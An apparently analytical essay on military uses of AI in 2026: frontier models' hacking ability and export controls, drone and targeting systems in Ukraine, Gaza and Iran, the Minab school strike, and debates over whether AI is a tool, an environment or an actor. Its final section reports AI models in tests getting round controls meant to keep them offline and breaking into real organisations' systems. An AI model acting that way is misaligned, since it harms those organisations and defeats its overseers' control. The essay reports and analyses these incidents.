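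General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for attacking and defending networks. He set up a task force across the two organisations to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on their most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays reporting by Politico, says the immediate trigger was AI that could find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. But Cyber Command was already taking more interest in AI. It got its first dedicated AI budget in 2026 after years of preparation, and its elite national mission force had its own AI task force.

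Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, wanted to be able to use any strong model, including a Chinese one. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he also ruled out releasing a hacking tool with no human in control. Similarly, the commander of Army Cyber Command, which has its own task force, told DefenseScoop that no agent was yet allowed to accept risk on its own behalf. These officers had become more eager to use AI, but they still did not think it should act on its own.

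### "Not in weeks but in hours"

The most alarming description of Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. He told a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to Rudd. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models before release, and the claim helped his case.

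Warner was relaying a conversation about a controlled test. The NSA's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses first, had used Mythos on internal systems, and no outsider had broken in. After The Economist quoted Warner's remark, people on social media turned it into a confirmed breach of the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said the words shouldn't be read literally, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools and under very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* traces how the quotation lost its context.

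Two other officials, both anonymous, gave milder accounts. One told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The other told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time, according to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment, and Rudd has not publicly confirmed either version. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) makes the much milder claim that AI "holds the potential to change the character of war".

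Even Warner's version would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because human red teams often get into military systems. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described a two-person team that got into a weapon system in one hour and took full control of it in one day. So a break-in within hours could have happened without any great advance in AI. A better test would compare Mythos with a skilled human team on the same networks, starting with the same access, but nobody has published such a comparison.

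### The export-control order

On 12 June, a day after Warner spoke, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was the first time the government had applied export controls directly to an AI model. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days before the order. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

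There is no sign that Warner's remark caused the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 100 security experts and executives, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, also asked the government to lift the order. According to the Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press (2026), they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

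Parts of the NSA and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order, which was meant to help them. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on its future models. The department kept the right to reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the administration's worry went beyond its quarrel with Anthropic.

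On the day the controls ended, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Fable 5 went back on sale around the world the next day. The government evidently thought that safeguards and a promise to cooperate made the sale acceptable, though it does not allow nuclear weapons to be sold on those terms.

### Good news for defenders?

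Two senior Pentagon officials had reacted to Mythos quite differently that spring. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a technology conference in Washington that the first word she thought of was "success", because American industry had built something so powerful (DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos*). She expected AI to help programmers write secure code from the start and to cut the time needed to fix flaws from weeks or days to minutes or seconds. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, pointed out that the flaws had always been there, and said people could now find and patch them faster, but also exploit them faster.

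Both officials played down how special Mythos was. Michael called it "just slightly ahead" of models that other companies would release within a year or so, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense*. His department had reason to say this because it was fighting Anthropic in court, but the results for GPT-5.5 suggest he was right. His point also makes the demonstration more important to defence planners, since Washington would struggle to control an ability that every leading company will soon have.

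Once a flaw can be found, defenders gain only if they fix it before attackers use it. A browser company can send its users a repair within days of finding a flaw. The owner of a power station may have gone years without updating its software, because an update could stop the turbines. Dan Hendrycks, whom Goldstein quotes, regards this as the main danger, because models like Mythos could let small groups attack such places. Sutton acknowledged a similar problem at the Pentagon, which runs a lot of old software and would have to upgrade it faster.

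Sutton and Hendrycks can therefore both be right about different networks. The old networks matter more strategically, because a government might give way in a crisis if it feared losing electricity and water, but is unlikely to do so out of fear for its web browsers.

### Tests and real attacks

For months officials saw many more flaws being found but no matching wave of attacks. Experts had still not seen one when Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned on 3 November that Britain could soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said this was because people could now find and use old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because AI had invented new ways to attack.

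Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers mostly combined free hacking software, written for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little. But they exploited only known weaknesses, gave a typical attacker no new ability, and made so much noise that defenders could easily detect them. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

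This evidence comes from the field, so it bears more directly on how AI affects a country's security than any laboratory test does. It supports Sutton's older description of AI as a force multiplier for attackers much better than it supports talk of revolution. But attacks that are merely cheaper can still do a lot of harm if thousands of groups can now afford them. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

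A week after that report, a new test prompted the NCSC to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The AI Security Institute had built Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

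The test conditions again helped the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. But the institute isn't selling a model, and it reported every completed run rather than only the best one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The result should persuade an official that frontier models can break into a moderately secure network unaided. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could get past an alert defender, which a hostile state would need to do to reach a military network in a crisis.

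The NCSC's two statements are compatible because in November it was describing what criminals and states were doing with the tools they had, and in December what the best models could do in a test. How soon attackers have tools that capable depends partly on how quickly open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, catch up with the best models. In 2025 open models trailed by six to ten months in the AI Security Institute's evaluations, and the institute has since measured a smaller gap. It warns that the latest advances may be harder to copy. If they aren't, attackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2027.

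## What has the use of AI in war shown?

Tests leave out most of what makes war difficult, such as an enemy who adapts and staff who are tired or badly informed. Armed forces have now used AI on a large scale under these conditions in three wars: Ukraine, Gaza, and the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In each war AI made some part of the fighting faster or more accurate, but it is much harder to show that it helped a government achieve its aims.

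### Drones in Ukraine

Drones cause roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to an article in the US Army War College's online journal (Kirichenko, 2025). Kirichenko reports that AI has raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link. The software takes over for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts the link. Adding it to a drone can cost as little as $25.

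A unit uses two or three drones for each hit at 30 to 50 per cent accuracy, and 1.25 at 80 per cent. The same stock of drones produces 1.6 to 2.7 times as many hits at the higher accuracy, which is a large tactical effect if the figures are right. Kirichenko doesn't say who measured them or how. KiprInform noted that pilots still flew most drones in June 2026, so the figures can't describe the whole fleet. Units may also give the guided drones to their best crews, which would make the software look better than it is.

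Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that are already striking targets. In *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, analyst Noah Sylvia finds that most of them use AI only to recognise and track objects in video or to help a drone navigate when satellite signals are jammed. The Sky Sentinel gun turret can in theory shoot down drones by itself, but its crews rarely if ever let it. Remote operators aim the guns because Russia keeps changing its drones and Ukraine doesn't have enough good data to train the turret's model on them.

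Sylvia thinks Ukraine owes more to DELTA, a platform that combines information from sensors and units and now also covers targeting and planning. AI can only analyse data that somebody has already collected and connected.

Observers disagree about what the front line shows. Arquilla, a long-time American defence analyst, sees the start of a transformation. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he describes operators who each guide several drones towards the battle and pick out targets, then leave the final attack to AI. He expects coordinated swarms to follow. Others see a return to attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down. Biddle, who thinks how forces are used matters more than their technology, took roughly this view in 2023.

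The slow-moving front in Ukraine can be read as evidence for or against AI's strategic significance. Arquilla points out that Russian troops have recently gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916, and he gives AI-guided drones some of the credit. A sceptic can reply that the front barely moved in 1916 either. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a weapon can transform tactics and still lead to a stalemate, as the machine gun did. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that both Russia and Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, so some of the advantage cancels out.

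Drones are strategically significant because they have helped Ukraine to survive as a state, which is a political aim. How much AI contributed to that is unknown. In the attack on Russia's bomber bases in June 2025, according to Kirichenko, drones damaged 34 per cent of Russia's long-range bombers, and AI helped them to hit each aircraft where it was most vulnerable. But the attack also depended on people smuggling the drones across Russia to the airfields, so it doesn't show how much of the drones' effect was due to AI.

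### Target lists in Gaza

The evidence from Gaza is weaker, because much of it comes from anonymous Israeli officers. The Israeli military acknowledges using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends places to attack, and says it produces targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day, half of which the forces attacked.

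A second system, Lavender, marks people as potential targets, and Kirichenko mentions that it reportedly identified up to 37,000 with links to Hamas. The figure comes from the Israeli magazine +972, whose sources said in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name and knew that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that error rate, a list of 37,000 names would have contained about 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

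AI's effect on pace is fairly well established, but the quality of the checking is disputed. A force that finds 100 targets a day never has to stop bombing for lack of them, whereas one that finds 50 a year runs out within days of starting a campaign.

Arquilla links the software to the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians, and argues that the people who are supposed to make the final decision tend to defer to the machine. That may be so, but the same officers told +972 that early in the war their commanders had decided to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. Under that rule, even perfectly accurate software would have led to many civilian deaths, so we can't tell from the death toll how much harm the software itself did.

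Israel's stated aim was to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force. When a ceasefire took hold in October 2025, after two years of war, Hamas had lost most of its leaders but still controlled part of Gaza. Israel had badly weakened Hamas, which an Israeli general could fairly call an achievement. But a shortage of targets is unlikely to explain why Hamas survived.

### Maven and the first thousand targets

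The war on Iran is better evidence of what AI does for a great power. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the total at more than 5,500, or about 460 a day. He credited AI with part of this. According to France 24's *Streamlining the kill chain* (2026), he said humans would always decide what to shoot, but AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". By the summer, a panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* was discussing more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes.

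The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and older databases on one screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone approves it.

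Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia argued in April that the public had misunderstood all this. In RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) they object to the picture of a machine that takes in raw data and puts out a finished, approved target. Maven is a platform that holds many tools, and AI helps with separate steps:

- spotting, classifying and tracking objects and people
- proposing and comparing plans
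- matching weapons to targets
- estimating harm to civilians
- assessing the damage afterwards

Some steps are more automated than others. They also complain that the fuss over targeting distracts from AI in logistics, training and translation, which gets less publicity but is changing how American forces work.

They do say that the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate, and that AI seems to have made it possible. This may overstate AI's role. According to the US Air Force, the coalition struck nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or more than 600 a day. The comparison is rough, because one target can have several aim points and most of those in 2003 were Iraqi ground forces. Still, it suggests that a big air force could strike at roughly this rate without Maven if it had enough people.

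The main saving from AI may have been in staff. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven in exercises had needed about 20 people to match the targeting work of a 2003 headquarters cell of some 2,000. A saving like that is valuable to any commander, but it leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some other counts are higher. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, reports that at least 95 people were wounded.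 It says that as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, though it had said that they "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The school building had once been part of that base. Air Force Times reports that a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own website by 2026. American databases still listed the site as military.

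Most of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from leaks. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that in October senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The leaks describe several failures, each of which someone could have caught.

An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note about them. The people who prepared the strikes never saw the note because it was stored in a system that didn't connect to theirs, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report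 reveals* (2026)). According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg report, sources said that Maven then recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The Pentagon had cut the number of specialists in preventing civilian harm, and those specialists never assessed the site.

Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Hüsch and colleagues agree, and blame a lack of human diligence. The 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a good precedent for this view, because planners relied on outdated maps and databases and no AI was involved.

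But software can make a human error worse. At Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven quickly moved an old mistake from a database to a strike list, in a form that busy people were inclined to believe. A slower process might also have failed, but it would have given more people a chance to look at the wall, the separate entrance and the website.

AI might also have prevented the strike. Image software is good at comparing old and new satellite photographs, but Semafor found it unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which now flags inconsistencies and helps analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven still can't correct the databases it relies on.

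The worst known error of the war, at Minab, passed through an AI-enabled system, and the officials involved responded by giving the system more to do. They evidently regard the error as a fault in a useful tool.

### How long does a reviewer have?

Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision is worth little if they have no time to think. Arquilla estimates that they had just under three minutes per target, based on an average of 500 targets a day in the opening weeks. He calls this "a terrible rush" for the person who has to approve the strike, and he isn't surprised that bombs hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals.

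His calculation assumes that one person reviews every target in turn, day and night. With several reviewers, the time available for each target is 24 hours multiplied by the number of reviewers on duty and divided by the number of targets that day. Fifty reviewers could have spent nearly two and a half hours on each target.

| Pace | Reviewers on duty | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 500 a day | 1 | 2.9 minutes |
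| 500 a day | 20 | 58 minutes |
| 500 a day | 50 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 50 | 3 minutes |

The last two rows use a pace that Arquilla says the US Air Force hopes to reach with AI. At that pace, spending 2 hours 24 minutes on each target would take 2,400 reviewers on duty at once. A command is unlikely to provide that many, especially if it adopted AI to save staff. Arquilla's worry is therefore better founded for a future war at that pace than for the one the air force fought in March.

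Even an accurate figure for how many minutes reviewers spent on a target would not show how well they checked it. The school at Minab had been in the databases for years, so in one sense there had been plenty of time to check it. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Five minutes with a recent photograph might have saved the school, but two more hours with a ten-year-old record would not have.

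An outsider judging the quality of review would need to know how many people checked each target, how many targets they had checked before the war, and how old their images and records were. It would also help to know how often reviewers rejected recommendations, but that figure is ambiguous by itself. If they rejected 1 per cent, the recommendations may have been excellent or the reviewers may have been approving them with little scrutiny.

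One way to tell whether reviewers are checking targets or deferring to the system is to slip some targets known to be wrong into the queue and count how many they catch. Airports test their baggage screeners like this. The Pentagon has published no such results for Maven. The closest figures, from 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. These figures are old and concern identification rather than review, but they are a reason for staff not to defer to the system.

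A faster tempo also multiplies any remaining errors. If 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong, a force that strikes 50 a day makes, on average, one mistake every two days, while a force that strikes 500 makes five a day. Commanders who increase the rate of strikes tenfold have to cut the error rate to a tenth to keep daily accidental harm at the same level. A guest commentary for RUSI accepts that AI gave the Americans an advantage in tempo, but argues that human deliberation had been "compressed to the vanishing point". Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

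### What did the bombing achieve?

By December 2026 the US-Iran war was in its tenth month, and Washington was relying on economic pressure (Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war, at 2026-end* (2026)). Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that two diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting by August but produced no lasting agreement. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) added that Iran's nuclear programme remained unresolved and that the war was draining American military stocks. Iran had suffered heavy military losses but could still disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil.

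Arquilla argues that AI sped up strategic bombing, a method that seldom works. He cites the American record of bombing enemy homelands. In Korea, American bombers flattened Pyongyang and other cities, and the war ended in a draw. They dropped more on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany, and the United States lost. In Kosovo in 1999, bombing contributed to Serbia's withdrawal but did negligible damage to the Serbian troops who had hidden. Air force generals and Pentagon officials have told Arquilla they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing work, a hope he traces back to Billy Mitchell. He thinks it can't, because lack of speed wasn't the reason bombing failed.

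Arquilla praises military AI for supporting troops with drones, predicting when aircraft need repair and managing supplies. He objects to one use of AI rather than to the technology itself, which makes his criticism more credible.

There are fair objections to his argument. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* points out that the United States also used naval fire, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame airpower alone. Nobody knows how the same campaign would have gone at half the speed. The war also isn't over. Shuker and Milburn (2026) wrote in July, in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace, but there was still no peace five months later.

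Cooper and Arquilla can both be right, because Cooper was talking about how fast his staff could work and Arquilla about how Iran's government responded. Marcus makes the same distinction in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He quotes from memory an unnamed diplomat who thought that Washington had underestimated Iran's resilience and failed to foresee its countermoves. Finding targets faster does not correct such misjudgments of a government's will. The drain on American weapons stocks suggests another limit, because a force that uses AI to find targets faster also uses up its weapons faster. At 500 targets a day, with one weapon for each, it uses 15,000 weapons a month.

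The war is good evidence that a very high tempo isn't enough to produce a political result. It is not evidence that tempo is useless, and a high tempo might have achieved more in a different war.

### Could AI have saved Russia's first strike?

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may have been such a war, and its first days are a fair test of Knighton's belief that the faster adopter wins. Could tools like Maven have let Russia destroy Ukraine's air defences?

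Russia opened its invasion of Ukraine with around 100 missile strikes and attacks by about 75 aircraft on air defences, depots and airbases, according to Lawrence (2022). In mid-April the United States judged that Ukraine's air defences were still largely intact. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) explain much of the failure in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*. Russia hit about 75 per cent of the fixed defence sites within 48 hours, but Ukraine had already dispersed many of its launchers and aircraft. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reports that Russian commanders were wrongly told the defences had been destroyed, and sent aircraft over Ukraine that the surviving launchers shot down.

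Better software could have searched new images for launchers that had moved and planned another strike before they moved again. It could also have compared photographs from before and after each attack and shown that many of the missiles had hit empty ground.

Both uses require recent images, which depend on having enough satellites and drones over the right places, and a way to get those images to the people who plan strikes. Russia was weak in both respects. Minab shows that even the United States, with far better sensors, could fire missiles at a place based on a record that was years out of date. Software also cannot do much for an army whose officers prefer to report success. Ukraine would have adapted too, with decoys and more frequent moves. AI alone would therefore probably not have been enough, though AI with better reconnaissance and more honest reporting might have been.

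If Russia had found Ukraine's air defence launchers a few days sooner, it could have had a strategic effect, perhaps deciding who governed Ukraine. Russian columns were already advancing on Kyiv, and aircraft flying freely overhead could have attacked the city's defenders while the outcome was still open. The American campaign against Iran began with much faster targeting, but no army was advancing on Tehran to take advantage of it.

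## Is AI more than a tool?

Most senior officials talk about AI as a tool that can be fixed and returned to use when it goes wrong. The Pentagon treated Maven this way after the strike on the school at Minab, correcting the system and continuing to use it. Some practitioners think "tool" is the wrong word, and they gained a new argument in the summer of 2026, when several AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests.

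### Three claims about AI

On the tool view, people choose the aims of AI systems and remain responsible for what those systems do, so AI changes only how states fight. On the environment view, AI alters deterrence, escalation and how long leaders have to make decisions for every state, even those that never adopt it. On the actor view, AI systems pursue courses of action that no person chose.

An official can hold all three views at once, because the tool view is about who is responsible for AI, the environment view is about whom it affects, and the actor view is about where its actions come from. The tool view would be wrong if AI systems regularly did things for which no person could fairly be held responsible, and the environment view would be wrong if a state could ignore AI and carry on as before. The actor view would be wrong if every surprising act by an AI system turned out to be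 either something a person had ordered or a malfunction.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, defend the tool view most carefully, although they write about people's importance in war and don't use the label. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from what is already known, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that recent AI has made prediction much easier but has done little for judgment.

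Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to a vehicle being a rocket launcher and 10 per cent to its being an ambulance. A commander who values destroying a launcher at 1 and counts hitting an ambulance as a loss of 5 should fire, because the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If hitting the ambulance counts as a loss of 20, the expected value is −1.1 and the commander should hold fire. The decision changes when the loss exceeds 9. More photographs cannot settle whether the right figure is 5 or 20, and it may change overnight if ceasefire talks begin.

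In economics, a fall in the price of one good raises demand for the goods used with it, so when bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Likewise, as AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable. A force that can classify a thousand vehicles a day, for example, has to decide how to respond to each of them.

Sometimes people can state their judgment precisely in advance, and a machine can then apply it over and over. This concentrates power at the top, since one general's rule settles thousands of cases. When the right choice depends on local details, somebody has to judge each case, and decisions spread down to junior staff. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by these two conditions:

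| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgments | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They argue that war mostly lacks both clean data and agreed aims, because the enemy hides and lies, and ministers, generals and allies want different things. AI should therefore make people more important to military power. They see the same pattern in earlier automation. Engines and guns mechanised action, and digital sensors and networks automated much of the observing, but each step created new work for people elsewhere in the process. The British headquarters that Knighton complained about fit this account well, since they grew as they filled with computers.

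Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that once software gets good at solving a problem, an intelligent enemy has a reason to change the problem. The enemy can corrupt the data too, or attack leaders' judgment by spreading disinformation and dividing allies. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be longer and less decisive. A small example of this adaptation is Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turret, which people still aim partly because Russia keeps changing its drones. The unfinished war on Iran fits their forecast, though bombing campaigns dragged on long before AI.

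### Agents that plan and act

The argument assumes that AI is a prediction machine. That was a fair description in 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that recent advances had not come from progress towards automating the human mind. They kept their conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), a fuller, peer-reviewed version. AI agents are a harder case for the argument because they receive a goal and choose the steps themselves.

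Many of those steps involve judgment in the economists' sense. An agent ordered to map an enemy's supply network, for example, has to decide whether a faster search is worth a higher risk of discovery, whether to enter a hospital's computers because the army buys medicine through them, and when it has learned enough. The officer who wrote the order probably didn't decide how much weight to give each of these considerations. The agent's choices will still imply weights, which will come from its training.

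Agents weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI will make people more important. They assumed that work stops until people supply the judgment, but an agent keeps working, using values that nobody has examined. Their advice becomes stronger, however, because it matters more that people state what they want before the agent starts.

The premise about data is also weaker than it was. A language model already has broad knowledge and can read a badly written patrol report, which an image classifier trained on tidy examples could not. But there are no records of a war between the United States and China for a model to learn from. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favourable institutions, which may be absent in war. An online shop can test a new model on millions of customers under enforceable contracts, and few of those customers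 try to fool it.

Even software that only advises can take over some of the judgment. According to an article for CSIS, AI does make human involvement more important, but the line between machines that predict and people who judge is likely to become increasingly blurred. If a planning tool shows a commander three ways to cross a river, it has already ruled out the others, and the commander may never learn what they were.

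### A condition that states cannot opt out of

The environment view became prominent recently because of the 2026 survey of American practitioners. Asked about the biggest gap in their community's understanding of AI, one respondent complained that people think of it as a thing to buy, when it is really "a strategic environment" that changes how deterrence and escalation work and how long leaders have to decide. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the difference is that people choose whether to use a tool, whereas they are already operating inside an environment.

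In the heading of their ninth finding, they write that "experts urge" this shift, but in the text below they attribute it only to "some responses" and give no number. The finding therefore shows only that the idea has supporters in the American security community. Because the foreword highlights the finding, readers could easily take it for a majority opinion.

One way to test whether AI is more than a tool is to consider how it could affect a state that buys none. Suppose the state hides its missiles on trucks that move every four hours, and a rival needs six hours to spot a truck and hit its location, so the trucks are safe. The rival then adopts AI and cuts the delay to one hour. If it spots a truck at a random moment during a stop, the truck now has a 75 per cent chance of still being there when the rival's missile lands. To be safe again, the trucks have to move at least every hour,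 which takes more fuel, crews and sites. Although the state has not adopted AI, it has less time to decide and a stronger reason to fire early in a crisis.

AI-generated misinformation can also affect governments that have no AI programme. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let anyone generate false satellite images. Within a day, people were circulating pictures that seemed to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and governments would have had to work out whether the terminal was burning.

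AI may also change deterrence. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how frontier models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when they are automated, because people then have less control over whether to carry them out. A state facing such a threat has to respond, whatever its own policy on automation.

All this supports the environment view, but much of it was also true of railways. By 1914 a country's safety depended on how fast its neighbours could move armies by train. French loans were paying for new Russian lines towards the German border, and German generals feared that Russia would soon mobilise too quickly for their war plan to work. Germany would have faced the same threat even if it had used railways less itself. Radio had similar effects. In the 1930s German stations broadcast Nazi propaganda into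 Austria, and giving up its own transmitters would not have helped the Austrian government.

Other states' tools are always part of a state's environment, so the environment view is correct about AI but doesn't set it apart from other tools. AI is harder to observe than railways were, since German officers could count Russian tracks, but that is a difference of degree.

Railways also show how the view can mislead. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, encouraged by a misleading telegram from London, wanted to send the whole army east against Russia and leave France alone. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men. After the war a general from the railway staff wrote a book arguing that it could have been done. If he was right, Moltke had treated his own staff's timetable as a limit that nobody could change. Officials who say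 that AI leaves leaders only minutes to decide may likewise be describing either a real constraint or a procedure that their own ministry could change.

Some respondents drew from the idea a more useful conclusion about states outside the contest between America and China. One suggested that the decisive competition may be over whose models third countries build into their governments, armed forces and businesses. A defence minister in such a country might never decide to adopt AI and still find that the ports, hospitals and telephone companies the army relies on all run on one foreign supplier's model.

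### Models that acted outside their limits

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that AI agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

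Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and then scanned about 481 million records without finding another as serious. In most of those records the model had no comparable opportunity, so the scan doesn't show that the behaviour is as rare as one in a hundred million.

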